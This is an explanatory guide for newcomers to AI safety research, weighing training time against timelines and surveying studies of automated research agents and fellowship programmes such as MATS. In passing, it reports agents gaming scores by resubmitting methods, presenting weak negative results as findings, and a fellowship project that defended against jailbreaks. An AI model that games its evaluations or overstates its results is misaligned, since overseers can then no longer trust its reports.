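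Someone who wants to learn how to train models could train small ones with a hidden flaw, then see whether other people's methods detect it. Someone who enjoys beating benchmarks could try to beat a lie detector's published accuracy on new subjects. Both would get the same experience of watching clever ideas fail, without helping anyone build a more powerful model.

Newcomers have far more safety projects to choose from now than in 2018, when Critch wrote his letter. Neither MATS nor GPT-2 existed then, and someone who wanted to work closely with advanced models often had to join a company or a strong university group. 80,000 Hours says there are now many more promising ways to reduce AI risk outside the leading companies, in government institutes, universities, and nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research. It says these often provide good career capital too. In June 2025, it published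 a list of 67 resources for learning technical AI safety.

Fellowship places are scarce, but anyone with a suitable computer can study an open model, whose internal numbers are free to download. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, says in the interview with Todd that researchers still understand so little about how these models work internally that people outside the companies can make real progress on interpretability. He thinks other alignment work depends more on access to the newest models, because new kinds of bad behaviour can appear with each generation.

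Working with open models on one graphics card can't teach a newcomer to run training across thousands of chips, so someone who needs that skill may have to learn it at a company. They should first ask about the company's safety team, since one of the advisers expects that people can often steer such a job towards safety projects. If they applied for a safety role, they should also check which role the company offers them, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to applicants who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks.

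## How do short timelines and AI research agents change the calculation?

A newcomer who spends two years at an AI company learning to train very large models needs some years afterwards to use the skill. The number of years they can expect depends on timelines, which are estimates of how long it will take AI to reach a decisive level of ability. AI research agents, which plan and run experiments with little human help, could also make the skill less valuable soon after the newcomer acquires it.

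### A break-even model

A small model, devised for this reference with made-up numbers, shows how much each of these matters. Someone who starts alignment work untrained produces 1 unit of useful work a year, while someone who trains first produces nothing for L years, then g units a year.

If people (or AI systems) will have made the decisions that matter within T years, a researcher has only T years to do useful work. Someone who starts now and produces one unit a year produces T units, while someone who first trains for L years and becomes g times as productive produces g(T − L). Training first therefore produces more if L is less than T(g − 1)/g. When T is 7 and training triples a person's output, the limit is about 4.7 years. Someone who trains for six years has only one left, and produces 3 units instead of 7. This is the usual argument against long preparation, and it holds even if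 the training is excellent.

Nobody knows T, so a more realistic model gives the window a constant chance of closing, at a rate of h per year. If h is 0.2, the window has about an 18% chance of closing in any one year and stays open for five years on average. The untrained person then expects to produce 1/h units. The trained person has an e^(−hL) chance of finishing training before the window closes and, if they finish in time, expects to produce g/h units afterward. Training first produces more in expectation if L is less than ln(g)/h, which is about 5.5 years when h is 0.2 and g is 3.

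Someone could train for longer than the window lasts on average and still break even, because there is a one in three chance that the window is still open after 5.5 years. If it is, they produce three times as much for another five years on average.

The limit is much shorter for people who have less to gain from training. If training raises output by 20% (g = 1.2), the limit is about eleven months. If training doubles output, it breaks even when it lasts as long as the median time until the window closes, because the person then has a 50% chance of never using it.

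The table shows how many times more productive the training has to make someone before it breaks even.

| Length of training | Window lasts 2 years on average | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| One year | 1.65 | 1.22 | 1.05 |
| Five years | 12.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Short timelines are therefore no reason to skip the six to eight weeks that Nanda would let newcomers spend before they worry about how important their project is. Someone who had never run an experiment would very likely become at least 9% more productive in that time. A five-year commitment is a terrible bet in the first column, though it is a good one in the last.

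The gain from training may also fade as AI gets better at the same tasks. If the extra output (the part above 1 unit) shrinks at a rate d once training ends, the limit becomes ln(1 + (g − 1)h/(h + d))/h. If d is 0.3 a year, half of the gain is gone after about 2.3 years, and the limit falls from 5.5 years to about 2.9. If half of the gain is gone after eight months, the limit is about 1.4 years.

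These are all break-even points, and the best length of training is usually much shorter. In the first example, someone who trains for 4.7 years produces only as much in total as someone who never trained. If each year of training added half a unit to yearly output, a person with seven years left would break even at five years of training but do best with two and a half.

The model undervalues training in one respect, because it assumes that people produce nothing while they learn, when they usually produce something. If the learner produces half a unit a year, the limit rises from 4.7 to 5.6 years with the fixed horizon and from 5.5 to about 8 with the uncertain one. So a training project can justifiably last longer if somebody needs its results.

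It also counts every year equally, though later or earlier years may matter more. If the last of the seven years is worth ten ordinary ones, perhaps because researchers can finally study the systems that matter, then the person who trained for six years produces 30 units and the untrained person only 16. But the person who trains would have to guess correctly when the last year was coming. Early work could instead be worth more if later researchers build on it, as they would have to in serial research, which Soares thinks the field is short of.

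### What the forecasts imply

Benjamin Todd described three scenarios for AI progress in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours. In the shortest, AGI arrives by 2029, and in the longest, progress levels off for decades. He doesn't think everyone needs to bet on the shortest, because people differ in how much they can already influence. A senior government official can already influence policy, so another degree might add only 20% to what they achieve, while it might triple a new graduate's output. If both expect the window to close at a rate of 0.2 a year, the degree is worthwhile for the official only if it takes less than eleven months, and for the graduate if it takes less than five and a half years.

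In February, Todd was shocked that forecasters with some of the best track records gave a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research in 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic has put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028, and Todd thinks many people at the leading companies agree. If the start of this automation closed the window, and the chance were spread evenly over the period, h would be about 0.35. The graduate's limit would drop to 3.2 years and the official's to six months.

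The AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI will improve, gives a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, put their own measurements of AI's research ability into the model and got late 2028, though they call the substitution naive. In Todd's longest scenario, AI is still a few decades away from outperforming people at most tasks.

These dates concern different events, but they still differ widely. Under the rule for training that doubles output, the break-even length is about two years if the median is late 2028 and 23 years if it is, say, 2050.

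Someone unsure which forecast to believe would do better to compare their options under each one than to average the dates. For example, a newcomer might give even odds to a short world, where the window closes at a rate of 0.35 a year, and a long world, where the rate is 0.03. If five years of training would double their output, they can expect about 19 units over a forty-year career with the training and 13 without it. Most of that output comes from the long world because it contains far more working years. Skipping the training is better only if a year's work is worth at least seven or eight times as much in the short world as in the long one. It might be, since fewer people would have had time to work on the problem. Much of the disagreement about planning for short timelines is therefore about how much more valuable work would be in the short world, as well as how likely that world is.

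In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AGI, which it thought companies might plausibly develop by 2030. It suggested that people check whether they are acting on their own best-guess timelines and consider plans that pay off sooner. One reader, who disliked the change, pointed out that if AI transforms the world in five years, people who have spent their careers on reducing nuclear risk should be doing their most effective work now. An experienced security engineer considering retraining in interpretability is in a similar position, because they would start well above 1 unit a year and so would lose more by stopping their current work.

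Todd has a plan for people who want to move into the field within months. They read eleven recommended articles and take an introductory course, then decide whether they suit operations, communications and policy, or technical research. They ask people at the organisations they would like to join what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate. Then they apply widely and build a portfolio project to show employers. He also recommends *How to get into AI safety in 3 months*, a step-by-step guide by Matt Beard, a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours.

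Three months is short enough to make up later on nearly any timeline. But Todd's claim that people without an AI background can get a role in a couple of months is about operations, communications and policy, where a former manager or journalist already has most of the skills. It doesn't imply that a beginner can become an independent alignment researcher that quickly. Even the seven-traps post, which warns against long study, allows six months to a year.

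### Agents that do the research

Learning a skill is a worse investment if AI can soon do the same work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents train a model out of bad behavior, a job many newcomers would like to have. The study covered ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

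For each failure, five agents built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model on one graphics card, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. Then it tried again. An automatic check disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

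Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had spent an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

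The comparison is unfair to the researchers, who couldn't see how their ideas performed and improve them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also ran a fairer test of whether agents need human direction. In 30 runs the agents started from a researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own. The two groups did about equally well. This is bad news for a newcomer who hopes to supply ideas while agents do the work, although all the agents had read the same literature, so they still had some human ideas to work from.

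In every run, someone had already decided which failure mattered and how to measure it. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find. They also warn that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify building one, so agents have nothing to optimise.

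Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without a score to improve. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public. They gave an agent, also built on Opus 4.8, each team's research question, six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and additional money for experiments. Each team then reviewed the agent's paper on its question as it would a conference submission. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

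The agents completed all of the engineering without help. They proposed directions close to the ones the human authors had taken, but tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

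Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an agent had written them, and AI companies have released stronger models since. The kinds of mistake are informative, though, because they involve skills that Nanda's newcomers practise in their sprints, such as knowing when to abandon an approach and what evidence would settle a question.

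Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to train a small language model in fewer steps. In its earlier tests, agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they focused on solutions people had already submitted, so this time the company cut off their internet access. Some models closed much more of the gap to the human record than others, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

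Agents do best where they get a reliable score every half hour. Beginners also improve fastest with quick feedback, so the skills they learn first overlap with those agents are best at. But agents' success on such tasks doesn't carry over to all work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the staff of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

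### Agents that judge it

Newcomers might hope that research taste will stay valuable after AI has made coding easy. *TastyBench*, a post about measuring taste in language models, separates strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). AI has made much clearer progress on tactical taste.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured tactical taste by separating it from coding. In eight machine learning tasks, the model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. They recruited 24 human experts to propose experiments under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Measured by the computing time needed to reach the same score, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was on average 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15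 to 4.37). A run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

The leading models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. If the value of knowing which experiment to run next falls in proportion, the decay rate of 0.3 a year in the break-even model is far too low for that skill. However, the quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. The experts had to work without AI help, so the figures don't measure how well a person would do with it. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that give quick feedback and told everyone which problem to solve.

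In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something closer to choosing the problem. They had a model write proposals for AI safety experiments and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5, discuss disagreements in pairs, and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed on which proposal was better an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

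With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would often score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance, so more capable models evidently don't automatically do better at this. But Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models could form a considered opinion.

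The human figures should also make newcomers cautious about advice. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time when they felt strongly. Some researchers disagreed about whether a technique would work, and some had misread the proposal. A newcomer whose idea gets a low rating from one mentor should ask why before dropping it.

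Other tests show a less clear split between strategy and tactics. *IdeaTaste* (2026) collected more than 90,000 proposals from six models that had seen research only up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose many of the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Human experts thought the proposals furthest from any human paper were the weakest, so the models probably weren't spotting opportunities that researchers had missed. In political science, by contrast, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading researcher's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

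These results conflict less than they seem to. At that level, *IdeaTaste* only requires a model to find a popular direction, which it can do by reading the field's recent work. Picking a better question than an expert did is much harder. The models in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests could also learn from failed experiments, which a model can't do when it proposes an approach in one go, as in *IdeaTaste*.

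A more immediate problem for newcomers is that a language model may approve a bad project idea. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.3, an older open model, on proposals that experts had labelled sound or unsound. With an ordinary prompt, the model recognised all the sound proposals but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A harsher prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. Newer models may do much better, but asking for specific flaws is safer than asking for a verdict.

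### Which skills keep their value?

Todd thinks that automating part of a job often makes the rest of it more valuable, at least for a while. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and their employment and pay have risen even though AI reads scans well. He expects skills to gain value if AI can't easily take them over, if they make AI more useful, or if society could use far more of what they produce. His examples include judgement in messy real-world situations and reviewing AI-written code. Alignment research skills probably meet the last condition.

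By this standard, writing a probe's code from memory is a poor use of time, and deciding what the probe should detect is a better one. Nanda leaves the choice of problems until late, but agents can now do much of what his early stages teach, so newcomers should perhaps practise judgement from the first week. Some MATS streams already test applicants' judgement, and papers are weaker evidence of ability now that AI can write them.

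Even judgement may not stay scarce for long. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic says people make less than 10% of the directional decisions in its work with Claude. If that is right, AI already makes most of the routine choices about what to do next, and people make a few large ones. A beginner is unlikely to be given those, so developing judgement early doesn't guarantee that there will be demand for it.

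The main objection to starting with judgement is that people develop it by doing the work. Suppose a newcomer has an agent carry out the probing replication, and it reports 97% accuracy in a confident summary. If near-duplicate statements inflated that figure, someone who once lost a day and a half to the same problem will check for them, but someone who has only read summaries may build the next project on the mistake. Agents make this kind of error, and occasionally they cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, which would fool anyone who didn't know how much scores vary between runs.

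*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so automated work could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. The field could then become confident that a dangerous system was safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone. People who can find such errors would be extremely valuable, but it isn't clear that a few months of debugging small models would prepare anyone to do so.

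None of these studies followed newcomers, so they can't show whether people learn judgement faster with or without agents. The evidence does suggest that hands-on practice should be shorter than it used to be and serve a different purpose. A newcomer who will rarely write a training loop again still needs to know how one goes wrong. They could do their first two or three mini-projects by hand, then let an agent write the code while they choose the question, write down what they expect, and look for reasons to distrust the answer.

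Agents also give newcomers more chances to choose what to study. If coding takes two days of a three-day mini-project and an agent reduces that to a quarter of a day, a newcomer could finish sixteen projects instead of six in four weeks, though reading unfamiliar code carefully would use some of the time saved. They would still have to wait to find out whether any of their questions mattered, because running experiments faster doesn't make the field respond sooner.

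For the probing replication, an agent might now rebuild the published result in an afternoon. A newcomer could spend the rest of the two weeks on a question the original paper left open, such as whether the probe detects truth or only what people commonly believe. They would need to collect true statements that are widely doubted and false ones that most people accept, then check every label. Other researchers or agents could use the resulting small test on later probes.

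## How do mentors and fellowships combine learning with impact?

Most fellowships rely on a mentor to judge which questions matter, and the newcomer learns to do research by working on one of them. For example, a mentor who works on lie detection may already know whether anyone will use a better test for truth probes, while a newcomer designing one alone would have to guess.

Suppose a mentor knows a team that plans to monitor a model with truth probes and wants to know which subjects the probes fail on. The newcomer from the earlier example could write the same code and track down the same bug, then test the probe on ten subjects the team cares about instead of on chemistry alone. The newcomer would learn as much as before, and the team would be waiting for the results. But the newcomer still wouldn't have chosen the question, so they would get no more practice at choosing questions.

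### What a mentor wants from a newcomer

Ethan Perez, who mentors for both MATS and Anthropic's fellowship, has published rough weights for what makes a good collaborator. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he gives 70% to getting ideas to work quickly, 20% to driving the project's direction, 5% to communicating clearly and 5% to everything else, such as being a good teammate. The 70% consists of 45 points for implementation speed and 25 for the ability to make things work. The 20% is split evenly between day-to-day decisions and the choice of research direction.

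A collaborator is working very fast if they discuss an idea with Perez one day and tell him the next whether it worked. They should have more results than they can cover in their weekly meeting. His advice for working this fast is to try an idea in a chat window before training anything, and to keep most experiments under about 16 hours. They can then run one overnight, look at the results in the morning and spend the day preparing the next.

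By these weights, one point for execution counts as much as three and a half for direction. Perez generally weighs execution even more heavily for junior people on a project he has scoped, because he is often the one setting the direction. The weights apply to experimental work on language models, excluding interpretability. He thinks most people can become good by these standards with 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice, and says he was still bad at implementing ideas quickly six months after he started research.

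Arthur Conmy, another mentor, told applicants for MATS's summer 2026 programme that he finds it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to execute quickly. Newcomers therefore need some skill at execution already, which is a good reason to spend Nanda's month on the basics before applying.

AI agents may change this arrangement. Perez's examples use GPT-4, and his weightings make the most sense when a person has to implement the idea. A mentor who mainly wants a well-defined idea tested by the next day can now give it to an agent, and may take on a newcomer mostly to check the results or to train a future colleague.

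### What borrowed judgement costs

Mentoring takes time from research. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reports that mentors spent a median of two hours a week, and an average of three, communicating with each fellow. For 95% of mentors, taking on one more fellow would have slowed their own projects.

A mentor who spends thirty hours on a fellow over ten weeks gives up that much research time. If an hour of the mentor's research is worth five hours of the fellow's (an invented ratio), the loss equals 150 hours of the fellow's work, or nearly four of their ten weeks. A fellow who only practised would not make up for that during the programme, so mentors have their own reason to offer questions they want answered.

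That winter, far fewer mentors found that the programme had advanced their research agenda than had hoped it would. MATS mostly attributes this to first-time mentors expecting more than ten weeks could deliver. Some useful work was still done, including a project on benchmarking interpretability methods that one mentor said wouldn't otherwise have happened.

A mentor can also be wrong about what matters. In the study by Baig and colleagues, even experienced safety researchers often disagreed about which proposals were better. MATS tries to reduce this risk by consulting experts with a range of views on research directions before it chooses mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS expected to accept only 80. MATS also tries to support a wider mix of research. After the winter 2023–24 programme, in which 37% of fellows' talks featured mechanistic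 interpretability, it decided to reduce that share and support more work on evaluations, oversight and control.

By the time a fellow picks a project, then, other people have already ruled out most of the questions they might have asked.

### Does the newcomer learn to judge?

This is convenient for beginners, but they may come to depend on it. A fellow could spend three months making a mentor's method work and publish a paper, yet still be unable to explain why anyone should want the method. One fellow in winter 2023–24 complained that their mentor wanted them just to code and not to ask or think about the high level.

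Around the time of its summer 2023 programme, MATS acknowledged the concern that fellows might defer to their mentors and fail to examine important assumptions. It said it encourages fellows to "own" their projects and tells them to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how a mentor sees the problem without just adopting that view. Fellows have far more contact with each other than with their mentors, and MATS tries to house people from different streams together so they hear other opinions. Several fellows had changed mentors during a programme when their interests diverged.

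None of this shows that fellows leave with better judgement. Talking with peers can show fellows that an assumption needs defending, but most of those peers are also beginners and may not know whether the defence is good.

Perez has a more convincing way to teach part of the skill. He wants junior researchers to take their general direction from someone senior, but to propose and rank the next experiments themselves whenever they present results. Collaborators then comment on the proposals. Someone who does this every week for three months gets about a dozen corrections from an expert. If they also write down which experiment they expect the mentor to prefer, they can see whether their guesses are improving.

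A fellow practices choosing the next experiment but gets much less practice deciding whether the whole project is worth doing. That question comes up mainly at the start, and the mentor has often settled it by then.

### The Research Plan

In winter 2023–24, MATS required every fellow to submit a Research Plan halfway through the ten-week program. Fellows had to describe a threat model (an account of how AI could cause serious harm), a theory of impact for reducing that threat, and a project that would put the theory into practice.

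Ten MATS alumni marked the plans out of 100, with 20 marks for the threat model, 40 for the theory of impact and 40 for the planned work. So 60 marks were for explaining why the project mattered, whereas Perez gives only 10% to choosing a research direction. The difference is reasonable, because Perez was describing who is useful on a project and MATS was preparing people to work without a mentor. The median mark was 76 overall and 32 out of 40 for the theory of impact. A good mark shows that the fellow can write a theory of impact that alumni find plausible, which is easier than finding one that is true.

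The timing also weakens the exercise. A fellow in week five has probably been working on the project for some weeks, so they are justifying a choice they or their mentor already made. If they can't justify it convincingly, they have five weeks left to find something else. They also have an incentive to hide their doubts, because MATS sometimes used the marks to decide who could stay for the extension. A one-page version in the first week would be a tougher test, since they would have less to defend.

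The plan was more clearly useful for raising money, because MATS modelled it on an application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future. At the start, 69% of fellows felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end, 82% felt confident or very confident. The fund supported 30 of the 42 fellows who applied for money to continue. But one alumnus of an earlier programme said that writing a proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took quite a bit of time away from research.

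MATS has since become less specific about what it requires. Its *Program Overview* for 2024 still called for a short plan about a month in, with a threat model, a theory of impact and a list of deliverables. In an older FAQ, MATS told fellows they were "required" to submit a plan. In the current FAQ, it says only that they "traditionally" do so, and doesn't mention threat models or theories of impact. Fellows should still expect to write something of this kind, but they can't count on the programme to make them defend the importance of their work.

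### Someone else to ask

MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows every week and help them plan and get unstuck. Perez tried this first with his own fellows in autumn 2023. A staff member asked each fellow how the project was going, what was holding it up and whether they had feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. He said these summaries gave him almost all the value of his own individual check-ins.

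Fellows can be reluctant to tell a mentor that they are stuck, because the mentor's opinion affects whether they can stay. A research manager is easier to talk to, although the manager also reports to the mentor. Some managers ask about more than progress. One fellow said their manager had encouraged them to think about their theory of impact, and another valued being able to question what they were working on and where it was going.

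Research managers provide something close to the outside check that newcomers working alone have to arrange for themselves. But 40% of the mentors who had a research manager thought the manager could have more research experience, and someone checking a project needs some research experience to tell slow progress from a bad idea. The median fellow estimated that research management had increased what they accomplished by 10%.

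### The extension

MATS originally described its extension as an opportunity for fellows who showed promise as independent researchers. In spring 2024 it lasted about four months. MATS considered mentors' endorsements and Research Plan marks. It also considered whether the fellow had secured outside money, partly because a funder would give an independent opinion of the research. It accepted 36 of the 50 applicants.

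The MATS-funded extension now lasts 6 to 12 months. Applicants need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and according to MATS (2026), reviewers also assess each applicant's plan and poster double-blind. About 80% of applicants get in, and about three quarters of all fellows continue into the extension, where MATS expects them to work with high autonomy.

Fellows no longer have to leave because a grant fell through, which helps those without savings. However, they also no longer have to convince a funder outside MATS that their project is worth paying for. Because most fellows go on to the extension, a place in it is weak evidence that a fellow is unusually independent.

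The main MATS programme lasts twelve weeks. If three quarters of fellows then stay for a six-month extension, the extension makes up about 62% of all fellows' time at MATS, close to MATS's own figure of 60%. Most of the finished work seems to come from the extension. In its review of the 2024 extension, MATS reports that fellows generally felt they had only started to build momentum in the first ten weeks and were far from having publishable results. Many said the extension is often the only time they produce work that outsiders can assess.

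About 75% of the extension fellows published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. MATS also reports a 57% rate of peer-reviewed publication, but describes it once as a share of all fellows and once as a share of those who published. If the second description is right, only about 43% of all fellows had peer-reviewed publications. Its surveys reached 16 and 18 of the 36 fellows, so neither figure is very precise.

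The twelve weeks are mainly for learning, and the extension gives fellows time to turn what they started into something other people can use. Three months is often too early for a newcomer to judge a fellowship project by its results.

### Who picks the project elsewhere?

MATS doesn't have a single policy on who chooses a fellow's project. In winter 2023–24, mentors most often shaped the project without fully assigning it. The streams on MATS's *Autumn 2026* page give fellows different amounts of freedom. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and let fellows choose their tactics. A biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide freedom to choose a project, including one the mentor hasn't considered, but has to agree that it is useful and viable. Researchers in the Anthropic stream pitch projects at the start, and fellows get about a week to try some out before they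 submit their preferences.

That trial week is a good compromise. Mentors have already thought about which projects matter, so the fellow can spend the week finding out which ones seem workable and enjoyable. The fellow also has to compare several serious projects, which gives them more practice at choosing than being assigned one would.

Other programmes balance learning and impact differently. ARENA, whose tutorials Nanda recommends, also runs an in-person course in London, where staff teach a set curriculum and participants finish with a one-week project. AI Safety Camp forms teams around projects it has already selected. LASR Labs matches people into teams of three or four, who work with a supervisor to take a research question through to a submitted paper. According to Anthropic, its fellowship starts with pitches from mentors, and fellows then choose a project and shape it with them.

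| Programme | Length | How people get a project | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 5 weeks, the first optional | Set exercises, then a one-week project | Technical skills |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, online | They apply to join a pre-selected project | Depends on the project |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | They join a team with a supervisor | An academic-style paper |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | They choose from mentors' pitches | A public output, such as a paper |
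| MATS | 10–12 weeks, often followed by 6–12 months | Depends on the stream | A presentation, and often a paper later |

What a project is expected to produce matters as much as who chooses it. ARENA's exercises don't need a theory of impact, because nobody presents them as a contribution. *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* (Nawab, 2026) describes LASR Labs' summer 2026 programme as designed for people ready to move from learning about AI safety to contributing to it. Someone who can't yet train a model would probably get more from ARENA, but someone who already can would waste several weeks there.

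A required paper also changes how people learn. Fewer fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS programme than at the start, whereas the number had risen during the previous programme. MATS thinks the winter fellows concentrated on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction. This helped their CVs, though more than 60% still thought they had published too little. A team that has promised a paper in thirteen weeks can't keep changing direction as Nanda's beginners do, so it makes sense to do his sprints first and join such a programme afterwards.

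The best example of a fellow's project with direct impact comes from Anthropic's fellowship, where a fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Given only a handful of example attacks, the method could block whole classes of them. Anthropic says this work became a key part of the safeguards for models it deployed under its stricter ASL-3 standard. *TASTE*, the study of how well models judge research proposals, also came out of the fellowship.

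The organisation that suggested the jailbreak project could also use the answer, which removed several of the uncertain steps in an ordinary theory of impact. The drawback is that a fellow adopts the company's view of what matters, including any blind spots that suit its business. Anthropic also chose these examples from the work of more than 200 fellows, so they show what is possible rather than typical.

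### How much do fellows improve?

In winter 2023–24, MATS asked fellows to rate themselves from 1 to 10 at the beginning and end of the programme. Their average ratings rose by 1.53 points for technical skill, 1.93 for knowledge of the main alignment organisations' agendas, 1.35 for research taste, and 1.25 for ability to construct a theory of impact.

On the research taste scale, a 5 means that a person can tell when they are stuck but may not find a better direction. An 8 means that they can usually find and pursue fruitful directions on their own. A gain of 1.35 is a bit less than half the distance between the two, which would be impressive after ten weeks if it were real.

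Fellows' ratings of their own skills might not be accurate. People who have just worked hard at something tend to believe that they have improved. Fellows can also underestimate their progress, because learning more about a subject may make them realise how little they knew at the start. Some fellows rated themselves lower at the end, and MATS thinks this realisation may be why, though it also suspects ordinary day-to-day variation.

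Even taken at face value, the ratings rose least for the skill that a theory of impact requires. The difference between 1.25 and 1.53 is small and could easily be chance, but it is notable because MATS gave fellows a workshop, a marked assignment and weekly discussion groups that should all have helped with that skill.

ARENA's participants reported larger gains on their own ten-point scales. In the early summer of 2026, the average rose from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluating language models. It is easier to go up three points in a topic you have barely studied than in general research ability, so these gains don't show that ARENA teaches twice as well as MATS. ARENA's participants also guessed that they would have needed about 9.6 weeks to learn the same material alone, compared with five on the course. One of them said the main benefit was having the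 structure and motivation to learn the material at all, rather than learning it faster.

Mentors' opinions are less likely to reflect a fellow's own enthusiasm, though mentors have reasons to think well of people they chose. Halfway through the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors thought 43 of 56 fellows (77%) could probably write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year if they wanted to. They thought 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and 9 could found a new safety organisation. Mentors didn't make these forecasts when the fellows arrived, so the 77% doesn't measure how much the programme had added.

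The fellows in the 2024 extension came from the same group, so the follow-up on them gives some idea of how the forecasts turned out. By December 2024, about ten months after the forecasts, MATS had found no clear case of a fellow who planned to do safety work at a leading AI company and got a job there, although several had tried. Of the 18 people who responded, 61% worked full-time on AI safety and three had no job. This comparison may make the mentors' forecasts look less accurate than they were, since anyone who went straight from the main programme to a company wouldn't have needed an extension. Still, it suggests that a mentor's confidence in a fellow is a poor guide to whether companies have room for them.

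Mentors' ratings are also a poor guide to which skills a fellow has learned. In four MATS cohorts, mentors rated fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A single factor accounted for 60–69% of the variation, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS selection data (in the section *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*). A mentor who thought that someone ran experiments well tended to rate them highly on everything else. A high rating therefore doesn't show that a fast implementer has also learned to judge what is worth implementing, though good fellows may in fact be good at everything.

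### What do alumni think they gained?

Two surveys asked MATS alumni how the programme had helped them. One, run by MATS in the first half of 2024, received replies from 72 alumni of the first four programmes, a response rate of 46%. Among those who had got past a first interview for a job, 49% said that MATS had helped by improving their research or technical skills, and 38% said that it had provided "legible career capital", meaning evidence that an employer can easily recognise. MATS seems to have put this question to only about 39 people, so the two answers differ by only about four people.

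The alumni valued their peers at least as much as their mentors. 82% rated their peers as either the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, and 72% rated mentorship that highly. A few thought they had lost something by taking part. One would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder.

MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025. The results appear in the unsigned analysis of MATS data, which counts how many respondents credited the programme with each kind of help:

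| Kind of help | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill is the most common answer, so it is misleading for the analyst to conclude that connections and résumés "dominate the list" and that alumni named direct skill development less often. The analyst may have been combining résumés, connections and references, which together received 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill. But one person could probably choose all three, so those mentions could come from as few as 30 people.

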